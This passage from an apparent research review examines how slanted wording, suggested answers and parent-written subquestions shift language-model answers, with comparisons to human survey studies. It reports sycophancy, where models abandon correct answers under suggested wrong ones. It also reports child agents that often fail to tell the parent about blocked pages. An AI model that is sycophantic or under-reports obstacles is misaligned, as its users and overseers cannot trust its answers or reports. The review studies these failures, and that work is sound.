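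The models also had no room to reason in their yes/no answers, because the software stopped each one after eight tokens, the short pieces of text that models write in. The multiple-choice results are more informative because they contain no negated questions. Strict accuracy in that format ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%, with about 33 questions per situation. The best model in that format, Phi-4, averaged 60% on individual questions, so the wording made it fail a large share of the situations it could sometimes get right.

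### What happens when the question is reversed?

Reversing the polarity of a question can show whether a model is answering the content or favouring one answer word. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 16 open models judged whether uses of a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, were wise or unwise.

Seven models kept the same stance under all three reversed wordings ("unwise", "a mistake", "something to avoid"). Four mostly answered no to both the original and reversed wordings, and none mostly answered yes to both. Five were mixed or impossible to classify.

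Researchers can separate caution from a habit of saying no by comparing two wordings, one in which "yes" means "use the tool" and one in which "no" does. They scored each question from −3 to +3 for how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, then estimated the score at which a model became as likely as not to endorse using it. A model that followed their rule would switch at about zero, and a cautious model would switch at a higher score. Let t be the model's real threshold and b its preference for the word "no". The measured threshold is t + b when "yes" means "use the tool", because the preference makes the model look more cautious, and t − b when "no" means "use the tool". The average of the two is t, and half their difference is b.

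| Model | Threshold, "wise" | Threshold, reversed | Real threshold (t) | Preference for "no" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |

Qwen3-14B and GLM-4-32B look equally cautious on the ordinary wording, where one answered yes to 23% of the questions and the other to 20%. The reversed wordings show that Qwen3-14B was in fact cautious, while GLM-4-32B was mostly answering no whichever way the question was worded. The value of −4.28 lies outside the range of the scores, so its sign is more trustworthy than its size.

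Neutral rewording had no such effect. When the researchers replaced "a wise choice" with five alternatives, including whether the tool was appropriate and whether using it made sense, at least 15 of the 16 models stayed on the cautious side under each one. A parent that tests a yes/no subquestion only with paraphrases would therefore miss a tendency to answer no.

Other models lean towards yes on other questions. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Mistral 7B correctly answered all the questions whose answer was yes in 31% of situations, but it never correctly answered all the questions whose answer was no. The two Phi models leaned slightly towards no. No single correction will work for every child, because the favoured word depends on the model and probably on the kind of question.

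### Suggesting the answer outright

A parent may not only slant a question but also include its own guess. To measure the effect of such a guess, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, gave seven open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in six African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They kept the 1,415 cases in which a model's first answer was correct. These came from only 100 underlying questions, each translated into all six languages.

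The model then received a follow-up in English that named a wrong option. The follow-up presented the option either as a possible answer or as the correct one, with or without an instruction to check independently. The table shows how often models switched to the wrong option, averaged over three sets of phrasing.

| Follow-up | No instruction to check | Instruction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the option as possible | 54.1% | 26.8% |
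| Presents the option as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Presenting the option as correct added 30 points on average. Telling the model to check halved the switching after a tentative suggestion but reduced it much less after a confident one. So if a parent writes "the clause applies, but please verify", the request to verify probably won't cancel the effect of the assertion.

All three wording changes moved answers in the direction expected of a leading question, but the size of the effect depended on the phrasing. Changing "Candidate answer" to "Correct answer" before the option added 42.5 points. Changing "A possible answer is" to "The correct answer is" added 28.5, and changing an instruction to "Consider" the option as the candidate into one to "Treat" it as correct added 20.1. In an extreme case from a separate test of Qwen3-8B in Twi, paraphrasing the suggestion cut switching from 70.8%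 to 4.2%, though the test covered only 48 items.

These figures compare a strong suggestion with a weak one, so they do not show the full effect of a suggestion. Another experiment in the same paper, with follow-ups in the African languages, comes closer to showing it. That experiment gave each model three follow-ups and recorded whether the model chose the wrong option at least once.

| Follow-ups | Chose the wrong option at least once |
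|---|---|
| Ask the question again, with no suggestion | 14.5% |
| Name the option and say not to rely on it | 27.6% |
| Say a previous answer suggested it and ask the model to check | 38.6% |
| Present the option as correct | 67.8% |

The first row gives a baseline rate of changed answers, since some models changed theirs without any suggestion. Naming an option nearly doubled that rate, even when the follow-up included an instruction to ignore it. A parent that writes "don't assume the clause lapses" may therefore make "lapses" a more likely answer.

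In this study the model had already answered when it saw the suggestion, whereas a child in a tree reads the guess and the question together. The single-turn test in *Talked Out of the Truth*, by Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), is closer to that situation. They tested GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and Mistral Small 4 on questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and maths problems. For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly, then asked that model the same questions again with a wrong answer in the same prompt.

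Flatly stating the wrong answer changed 58% of the correct answers on average, ranging from 31% for Gemini to 79% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Appealing to authority changed 45%, claiming that other people agreed changed 40%, stating a belief changed 30% and expressing strong conviction changed 24%. Some of these answers would probably have changed without any pressure, since each had been correct only once, but that cannot easily explain the differences between the five conditions.

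Islam and colleagues also paraphrased each kind of pressure in three ways. On a log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was about twice the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. The flat statement remained the most effective across paraphrases, but the order of the weaker conditions became less clear.

One possible reason that a bare statement changes models' answers more than an expression of conviction is that "The answer is X" reads as a fact about the problem, while "I am certain it is X" reads as someone's opinion. If so, decomposition trees are vulnerable to this effect, because subquestions usually present background as flat statements.

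### Stating a belief or asking for one side

A parent can also reveal a belief without claiming that it is true, or ask the child to argue for one side. *Confirming Our Biases?* (Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches using 160 prompts on ten topics, some factual, such as gravity, and others contested, such as abortion. Each prompt opened with a personal belief and ended with a yes/no question. Half also included an instruction to focus on evidence for or against the belief. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, answered each prompt ten times.

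The researchers balanced the prompts so that a model that ignored the slant would match it half the time. When the prompt only stated a belief, 43–57% of answers matched it, depending on the topic. When the prompt asked for one side, 63–84% of answers followed the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such requests least often (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro most often (84%).

Asking for evidence on one side changed answers even on matters of fact. On whether the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, 75% of answers agreed with the side the request favored. If models always answered correctly when the request and the truth agreed, they gave the false answer in half of the cases where the two conflicted. But a request for evidence on one side is an instruction, and some models obeyed it by bringing in curved surfaces, where the angles do add up to something else. The 75% figure therefore partly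 measures how well models follow instructions, not only changes in what they would otherwise take to be true.

The small effect of a stated belief is also less certain than it looks. The paper's text lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models with a significant effect, but its table gives a match rate of 51.5% and a p-value of 0.211, which is not significant. Gemini 3 Pro's match rate of 50.3% may understate the effect, because the 7.6% of its answers that took no side counted as not matching. Among its yes and no answers, 54% matched the belief.

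A stated belief had more effect in the study by Islam and colleagues, where it changed 30% of correct answers. Much of the difference may come from how hard the questions were. Training data contains countless statements that gravity makes things fall, whereas the models in the image study answered only 46–67% of the questions correctly before any pressure. If this explanation is right, a child should be easiest to sway on hard subquestions, where an independent answer is most useful to the parent.

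### Why would a model follow the question's lead?

One proposed cause is a standing preference for an answer word, like GLM-4-32B's preference for "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* reports that such a preference can be changed almost independently of ability. The experiment altered Qwen3-8B's internal activity in a direction linked to its yes and no answers, then trained a copy of the model to imitate the altered version. The copy became much more likely to say yes, but its ability to tell helpful tools from harmful ones did not change significantly. On reversed questions, most of the shift went the other way, as expected if the training had mainly made "yes" more likely.

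An answer-word preference cannot explain the multiple-choice results, where models chose between options rather than answering yes or no. The usual explanation there is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the evidence. Researchers commonly trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A model can therefore learn to agree with users if people rate agreement highly. Islam and colleagues credit this account to a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Awuni and colleagues cite the same paper as early evidence that models trained on human preferences can move towards a user's belief even when this makes them less accurate.

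Training on human ratings cannot be the whole cause. Confident suggestions moved all seven models in the African-language study towards the wrong option, including the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had not had that training. A base model continues text, and the most natural continuation after "Correct answer" and an option is to repeat that option. Training may strengthen this tendency, but the published results do not show by how much.

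Kim and colleagues offer a third account, in which the model reasons from an assumption in the question. This account doesn't require a tendency to please the user. An experiment by Islam and colleagues gives it some support. They took answers that had become wrong under all five kinds of pressure and replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, leaving the wrong suggestion in the prompt. On maths problems, 79% of the answers became correct again, so the suggestion had probably worked mainly by changing the reasoning. On pathology slides only 31% did, so something else also affected those answers.

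This may be why more reasoning does not reliably help. Adas and colleagues ran three models at medium and high reasoning effort and found almost no difference. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, however, reasoning made several larger models, including Qwen3.5-27B, less inclined to say no to the ordinary wording. Reasoning may weaken a model's preference for an answer word but still leave it open to a false assumption, because the model uses that assumption in its reasoning.

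Giving some weight to a suggestion can be reasonable, since a parent has seen the root question and may know more than the child. But the models did not seem to weigh suggestions by whether they were right. Awuni and colleagues found that, when a model's first answer was wrong, presenting an option as correct had about the same extra effect whether the option was true or false.

This makes a child's agreement hard to interpret, because the parent receives the same "yes" whether the child answered independently or repeated the parent's guess. Suppose the parent in the contract tree is 70% sure that the clause applies after redundancy, and a child working from the clause alone would be right 70% of the time. An independent "yes" should raise the parent's confidence to 84% (0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09)). If the child only repeated the parent's guess, the confidence should stay at 70%.

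## Are models more sensitive to wording than people are?

Whether models are more sensitive than people depends on the type of change. Models react more than people to typos, to the order of the answer options and to reversed yes/no questions about moral dilemmas. Both models and people react when an instruction replaces the answer labels, though models usually react more. A neutral one-word change had no clear effect on either. Models that answer without reasoning probably react more than people to gain and loss frames, but the comparisons are rough.

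This evidence also comes from single questions, not from working decomposition trees. Most of the models date from 2023 to 2025, and only one comparison with people uses models from 2026.

### How much does wording move people?

Survey researchers have studied how question wording affects people's answers since the 1940s. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 54% of Americans thought the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 75% of a similar group thought it should "not allow" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* and found a gap in the same direction.

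Leading questions can change what witnesses report. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going. The students' estimates were about 9 miles an hour higher when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "contacted."

In the best-known framing experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Seventy-two percent of participants chose the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people being saved, and 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. The Many Labs project repeated the test in 36 samples in 2014 and found an effect about half as large.

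All three experiments used wording that pushes people in one direction. Much less is known about how people respond to neutral rewording. In a survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of equivalent prompts from 1 to 100. The average rating differed by 17.7 points within a pair, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. But only about 13% of the participants changed any rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average difference, so this result deserves little weight.

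Researchers often guess how people would respond instead of testing them. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Webson and Pavlick found that models did surprisingly well with irrelevant or misleading instructions, and assumed that people would not. When they later tested people, the results contradicted that assumption. Many studies of slanted questions, including *FramingQA*, have no human baseline.

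### The same instructions for people and models

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between people and models. Both rated how offensive a text was, using five labels from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", and labeled the emotion in a text. Each task had a base instruction and nine altered versions.

Ten people, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, answered each version of each item, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The researchers ran five open models themselves: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon3 7B. Each model answered each version of every item 100 times.

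The table shows how far the answers under some altered instructions were from those under the base instruction. A higher score means a bigger difference. The model column averages the five published scores, and the last column gives the paper's significance test for people.

| Change to the instruction | Task | People | Models | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | Offensiveness | 0.31 | 0.06 | No |
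| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.32 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Labels in shuffled order | Emotion | 0.29 | 0.21 | No |
| Typos in the labels | Offensiveness | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
| Typos in the labels | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Seven-point scale instead of five labels | Offensiveness | 0.35 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Replacement labels | Emotion | 0.44 | 0.42 | Yes |
| Request to be careful | Offensiveness | 0.30 | 0.09 | No |
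| Request to be careful | Emotion | 0.34 | 0.07 | Yes |

The average across all 18 changes was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The standard deviation between changes was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. It would be misleading to conclude from these figures that people are more sensitive to wording overall, or that they are hardly affected by which words change.

### Why people's scores start at about 0.3

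People scored 0.31 when the instruction said "and" instead of "or". This one word probably didn't change how offensive they found a text. The score is high because each set of human answers is small, and two groups of ten people will rarely choose the labels in the same proportions, even with identical instructions.

The size of this noise floor follows from the definition of the measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P and Q be the shares of answers that each label receives under two instructions, and let M be the average of P and Q. Then, adding up over the labels:

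JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The result is zero when the shares are identical and 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when the two sets of answers have no labels in common. If two samples, each with n answers, come from the same distribution over k labels, the expected divergence is roughly (k − 1) ÷ (4n). For two groups of ten people and five labels, that is 4 ÷ 40 = 0.1, and its square root is 0.32.

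This is also the average score that Li and colleagues report for people, although they do not make the calculation. The match matters only if their scores are square roots of divergences. Their significance tests suggest that they are, although they call the measure a divergence.

Those tests use a chi-squared statistic, which for two samples of ten answers is about 40 times the divergence in nats. Changing "or" to "and" gave a total statistic of 562.9. The researchers used about a tenth of the offensiveness dataset, or roughly 150 items, so the average was about 3.75 per item. Dividing that by 40 gives a divergence of 0.094. The published score, 0.31, is the square root of this divergence. If 0.31 were the divergence itself, the total statistic would have been around 1,900.

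The noise floor is much lower for models because each gave 100 answers. The same formula gives 4 ÷ 400 = 0.01, whose square root is 0.1. The floor is even lower for a model that uses only two or three of the labels. The paper acknowledges that the smaller human samples may have raised people's scores. The calculation suggests sampling noise could explain nearly all of the 0.32, so people's higher average is not evidence that they are more sensitive.

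The noise also hides differences between wording changes. If a new wording added 0.03 to the true divergence, a person's score of 0.32 would rise to only 0.36 (√0.13), while a model's score of 0.10 would double to 0.20 (√0.04). People's scores would therefore vary less than models' scores even if every change affected both equally.

The way Li and colleagues chose the changes also favoured a wide spread for the models. They picked the six of nine versions in each task that had produced the largest, middling and smallest shifts in the models' answers. They did not select for extremes in people's answers, so comparing 0.03 with 0.14 exaggerates the difference between models and people.

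### What remains after removing the noise

A rough correction is to square the scores, which turns them back into divergences, and then subtract the squared score for replacing "or" with "and" in the same task. This leaves about 0.01 for people and 0.08 for models with reversed labels, 0.03 and 0.23 with the seven-point scale, and 0.09 and 0.18 with the replacement emotion labels. So models' answers changed more than people's under these rewordings, by a factor ranging from about two to more than ten. The smallest of these figures are very uncertain because the published scores have only two decimal places.

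The results for new labels are harder to interpret because comparing answers on a seven-point scale with answers on five labels requires a rule for matching the two, and part of the measured shift may depend on that rule.

The request to be careful had the opposite result in the emotion task, where the remaining effect was about 0.01 for people and less than 0.005 for models. People may have slowed down or doubted their first reaction. This is the study's best evidence of a wording change that affects people more than models, but it is weak because the same request had no significant effect on people's offensiveness ratings.

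Eight of the 18 changes significantly affected people's answers. The ones not in the table were a second set of offensiveness labels, added definitions and a request for a confidence score. The paper concludes that people are less affected than models by typos and reversed labels. The effects on people were smaller, but the reversed labels and one of the two sets of typos still changed their answers significantly.

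Some of these significant results may be false positives. The test treated answers to different items as independent, but each person rated 20 items, and a different group of people saw each version. A few unusually harsh raters in one group would change the answers to many items at once, which could produce significant results even if the instruction had no effect.

The study provides little evidence about ordinary paraphrases. Replacing "rate" with "evaluate" or "judge" gave the models scores of only 0.04–0.10 on offensiveness, close to their noise floor, but the researchers did not test those versions on people. The closest test that included people changed "or" to "and", which had no detectable effect on them. The experiment does not support the claim that neutral rewording affects models more than it affects people.

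Larger models may also be less sensitive to superficial changes. Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity score of 0.09 for typos in the offensiveness labels, compared with 0.51 for Falcon3 7B. But the seven-point scale affected the two models almost equally, with scores of 0.53 and 0.55.

### Do models have the same biases as survey respondents?

Tjuatja and colleagues asked whether wording that biases people also biases models in the same direction. They rewrote opinion questions from a large American survey in five ways that earlier research had found to change people's answers. Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times. The table counts how many models moved in the same direction as people, using the paper's own tests.

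| Change | Same direction as people | Opposite direction | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wouldn't you agree…?" | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Answer options in reverse order | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle option removed | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Don't know" option added | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The leading question usually affected models as it affects people, but the forbid/allow pairs did not. On those pairs, only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers shifted in the same direction as people's, while the three base Llama models' answers shifted the opposite way by 42 to 60 points.

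But some of the printed forbid/allow pairs differ by more than one word. One original question asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit, and the new version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that nobody should forbid. Another pair switches from advertisers using facial recognition to employers using it. People might also answer the two versions in these pairs differently, so the forbid/allow results are weaker evidence of a difference between people and models.

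The results for typos are clearer. The researchers added misspellings and scrambled letters to the questions. Earlier studies had found that such changes don't affect people's answers, but every model's answers changed significantly under at least some of them. Scrambling the letters inside each word moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 29 points, compared with 6 points for "wouldn't you agree" on the same questions.

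Training with human feedback appeared to make models more sensitive to typos. Typos significantly affected both a base Llama model and its chat version in 29 comparisons, and the effect was larger for the chat version in 23 of them. The same training may reduce sensitivity to leading wording, which often affected the chat models less than the base models.

People also tend to resist biased wording better when they are confident in their opinions. Tjuatja and colleagues found no such pattern in seven of the nine models. If newer models behave the same way, even a confident answer to a subquestion could depend on how the subquestion was worded.

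The study compared the direction of changes in the models' answers with the direction of known human biases, but it did not test people on its altered questions. It therefore cannot show whether "wouldn't you agree" changes models' answers more or less than people's.

### Gains, losses and news stories

The disease problem allows a rough comparison of how strongly wording affects models and people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios modelled on it, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick.

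The models chose the certain outcome 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the scenario described the outcomes as losses instead of gains. The gap was 50 points for Tversky and Kahneman's participants but about half as large in later replications, so several of these models were probably more sensitive to the wording than a typical group of people would be.

The study also tested 198 students, who could open up to four cards with extra information before choosing. When they opened at most one card, they chose the certain outcome 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% of the time in the loss scenarios, a gap that rounds to 19 points. Across all their decisions, the figures were 67% and 56%.

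Those gaps are smaller than any of the models' gaps, but Chandramouli and Gernand decline to compare the sizes. Every student received the outbreak and the fund framed as gains, then the storm and the wildfire framed as losses, so the students' gaps mix the effect of wording with the effects of topic, order and fatigue. The models received every topic in both frames.

Extra information reduced the effect in most models, but unevenly. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Much of the fall could come from the cards' content, most of which counted against the gamble. A parent that attaches the full contract clause to a subquestion may therefore weaken a frame's effect on some children but not others.

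Reasoning models may be less sensitive than people to gain and loss frames. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik that compared 20 models and included a matched human experiment. Conversational models reacted to these frames, but reasoning models did not.

A large wording effect in a model also doesn't show by itself that models are more sensitive than people. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), changing the prompt to a logically equivalent version raised the share choosing option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. Without a human group facing the same choice, we can't tell whether people would shift by less than those 64.5 points.

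*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares the newest models with people. It uses an earlier experiment in which people read news-style messages about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy and then rated federal spending. The models answered as imaginary Americans with given traits such as age, education and party.

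When the message matched the spending area, people's ratings moved by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen3.8-27B's ratings moved by 0.64 and Gemma 4's by 0.45 on the same scale. Qwen's effects were far too large, but their pattern across messages and spending areas was close to the human one (correlation 0.85).

This is good evidence that models overreact to persuasive messages when they imitate survey respondents. It is weaker evidence about models answering subquestions in a decomposition tree, because they aren't imitating anyone and their questions usually have correct answers. A model told to play a Republican who has just read about crime may exaggerate the reaction because it treats the message as a cue for how to play the part.

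### Answering "no" whichever way the question goes

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models had a wording bias that people did not share. According to the preprint, the models were GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, and the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues changed the phrasing of the question but kept the physical action the same.

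All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on whether the question was "Should I report my colleague?" or "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the pattern appeared across prompting methods and types of dilemma.

People had a different bias, a preference for doing nothing over taking action, which the models shared and showed more strongly. Researchers can confuse this preference with a habit of saying "no", because in many dilemmas "no" also means doing nothing. Reversing the wording distinguishes the two, much as it distinguished GLM-4-32B's preference for "no" from real caution.

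Even the labels on the options can distort a comparison between models and people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgements. They argue that earlier conclusions about how far models agree with people do not hold, because those studies did not separate the models' values from their reactions to the layout. Their experiment was on models, so it does not show how much the labels would affect people.

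### A group of people is not like copies of one model

Most human studies report the average answer of a group, which can be less affected by wording than the individual answers are. Suppose the parent in the contract tree asks ten junior lawyers whether the non-compete clause "surely" lapses after redundancy. The word may push one lawyer towards yes and another towards no, and a third may not notice it. Many of these errors cancel out in the average. Ten copies of one model are likely to react in much the same way, so averaging their answers would remove less of the error.

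Let σ² be the variance of the error that the wording causes in one worker's answer, and let ρ be the correlation between any two workers' errors. The variance of the average error across n workers is:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With ten independent workers, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 10% of its original value. If ρ is 0.6, the variance falls only to 64%, and adding more workers cannot bring it below 60%. These values of ρ are illustrative, since none of the studies measured it for wording errors.

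A group of people has an advantage only when its members respond to the wording differently. A loss frame or the word "forbid" pushes most people the same way, so averaging their answers does not remove the effect.

Bang and colleagues provide some evidence that a model gives a narrower range of answers than a real group does, even when it plays many different people. In one survey, the answers that OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol gave for members of the same party had a standard deviation only 41% as large as that of real party members' answers. The survey measured opinions rather than reactions to wording.

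Using several models could help, though perhaps less than using several people. In the emotion task, Li and colleagues ranked the neutral changes by how far each one moved each model's answers. The rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between models, so the models tended to be sensitive to the same changes. The rankings do not show whether the answers moved in the same direction.

A single person is a fairer comparison with a single model, but people remember their answers, so researchers can't ask someone the same question 100 times in a row. Asking again after a delay is a partial substitute. In one survey that Bang and colleagues used, people moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of questions when asked again ten days later. With standard persona methods, Qwen3.8-27B switched sides between two independent answers on 15–18% of questions, while Gemma 4 switched less often than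 people did under most of those methods. Models are therefore not always less stable than people when the wording stays the same.

The table gives the best current answer for each type of change.

| Change | Who moves more? | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral paraphrase | Unknown | A one-word change had no clear effect on people or models |
| Typos | Models | Direct comparison by Li and colleagues; known human results in Tjuatja and colleagues |
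| Order of the answer options | Models | Direct comparison, with five open models |
| New answer labels or scale | Both move, models usually more | Direct comparison, but the labels are hard to match |
| Request to be careful | Possibly people | Significant for people in one of two tasks |
| Gain or loss frame | Probably models without reasoning; possibly people when compared with reasoning models | Imperfect comparison by Chandramouli and Gernand; secondhand result for reasoning models |
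| News-style message | Models imitating survey respondents | Same messages for people and models in Bang and colleagues |
| "Wouldn't you agree…?" | Unknown | Six of nine models moved in the human direction, but no human sizes for the same questions |
| "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Unknown | Most models did not follow the human pattern, but some pairs changed the meaning |
| Reversed yes/no question in a moral dilemma | Models, except GPT-4o | Direct comparison by Cheung and colleagues |
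| Wrong answer stated in the prompt | Unknown | No matched test with people |

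## What happens when a parent model writes the question?

A parent model can change a child's answer by leaving out context, passing on its own guess or repeating slanted language from the root question. Researchers have documented missing context and mistaken guesses in systems where one model writes instructions for another. The evidence that slanted language carries over is indirect. A 2023 experiment found that answering subquestions in fresh contexts reduced the effect of a suggested answer but did not eliminate it, and no published study seems to have traced how the suggestion still influenced answers.

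In the contract tree, the three problems might look like this.

| Problem | Text the child receives | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Do twelve months and 20 miles go further than necessary? | The child doesn't know what the company is protecting or which country's law applies |
| Parent's guess | Confirm that this clause still applies to an employee who lost her job through redundancy. | The request contains the answer |
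| Inherited slant | How does this clause stop a disloyal sales manager from taking clients to a competitor? | "Disloyal" came from the company's account in the root question |

One subquestion can have all three problems. Model-written paraphrases that keep the meaning have little effect on average accuracy, so a parent model probably does more harm by adding or omitting content than by choosing different synonyms.

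### What the brief leaves out

A good brief gives the child everything it needs and nothing else. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 33 commercial models could write such briefs. Each of its 110 scenarios listed two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model either listed which pieces each role needed or wrote the prompts for the roles. An attempt passed only if every role received all the pieces it needed and no others.

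The average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best with 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra with 42.7%. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, these scores understate how often the models decide correctly. With four roles and ten pieces of information, a model makes 40 decisions, and one that got each decision right 96% of the time would pass only about a fifth of its attempts (0.96⁴⁰ ≈ 0.20).

The number of leaks is more informative. On average, models gave roles about 2.2 pieces of unneeded information per attempt, compared with 0.5 for GPT-5.5. Every scenario included one decoy, such as advice on how to format prompts, which could help the parent but no child. In the contract tree, a parent that pastes its whole file into every brief leaves nothing out, but every brief then includes what the client hopes to hear.

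Sun and colleagues scored the briefs, not the child models' answers. Their software looked for distinctive words and short phrases from each piece of information, so it may have failed some briefs that stated a fact in different words. They checked the software against 716 hand-labelled cases.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which models build AI agents for scientific and professional work, gives some idea of how often missing context causes failures. The lead model had details, such as that attachments would arrive as objects with three named fields, which the sub-agents writing the code could get only from its messages. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the software failed because the lead did not pass on a necessary field name it had. This is a minimum, because a detail that arrived after a sub-agent had written the code counted as the sub-agent's mistake.

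Most of these losses occurred in compliance-review tasks, where the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Some of that difference may arise because the affected builds were harder, which could both lower the score and make the lead more likely to omit something. These tasks also involved writing software, where one wrong field name can break the whole program. A child answering in prose might cope better with missing information, or it might fill it in with a guess that the parent never notices.

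*SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a research system with a main agent and sub-agents, reports that sub-agents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or look up facts the main agent has already confirmed. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, recommends that every brief state the exact question, the permitted sources and tools, the format of the reply, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty.

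The handbook also describes a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the parent's whole context instead of starting fresh. A fork can't lack context in the same way, but it also receives any slant in the original question.

### What the parent wrongly assumes

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of how a parent's guesses reach a child. The researchers asked four models for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one condition, a single model searched the web itself. In another, called forced delegation, a parent without web access had to send each item to a child that could search. The child was a copy of the parent model and started with a fresh context.

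Each set of questions had an older version and a recent one about facts from after the models' training. On the older questions, a single model and forced delegation both averaged 77% accuracy. On the recent ones, the single model scored 75% and forced delegation 66%.

The wording of the parents' questions partly explains this. The user supplied only a title, but parents often added an author or a medium, such as "novel" or "film". The table shows how often the added medium was correct under forced delegation, alongside the accuracy of the final answers.

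| Model | Added medium correct, 2014–2019 books | Added medium correct, 2026 books | Accuracy on 2026 books, single model | Accuracy on 2026 books, forced delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 6% | 91% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 21% | 85% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 22% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0% | 90% | 81% |

For example, a user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. The parent, GPT-5, asked its child for the release year of Lord Huron's song "The Night We Met". The child answered this question correctly with 2015, but the tree's answer to the user was wrong.

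In an example that is harder to excuse, GPT-5 asked for the release year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is also the title of a 2026 novel. The child found evidence of the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the parent adopted that answer.

A model that runs its own searches makes similar mistakes, though it adds less to its queries than a parent adds to its briefs. It can also recover more easily, because its context contains both its assumption and the search results. The child cannot tell that "film" was the parent's guess and not part of the user's question.

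The accuracy gap reflects more than wording, because children also ran into blocked web pages and often didn't tell the parent. On the recent questions about economic growth, where GPT-5 fell from 89% to 35% under forced delegation, telling children to report blocked pages raised the score to 44%. The models with the least accurate additions also don't always lose the most accuracy. Every medium Claude added to its briefs about 2026 books was wrong, but its accuracy fell by 9 points, compared with 31 for GPT-5. The error rates for added media cover only the briefs that named a medium, and GPT-5 added more information than any other model.

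Banning such additions would also rule out helpful ones. When a parent correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, the child found the right book. Details a parent adds from memory tend to help when it can identify the subject and to mislead when it can't, and hard questions are more likely to involve subjects it can't identify.

These parents guessed what the question was about. A parent can also guess the answer, as when it writes "Confirm that the clause applies." The best evidence on the effect of guessed answers comes from single questions and short conversations. In tests by Islam and colleagues and by Awuni and colleagues, naming a wrong answer led models to abandon a large share of their correct answers.

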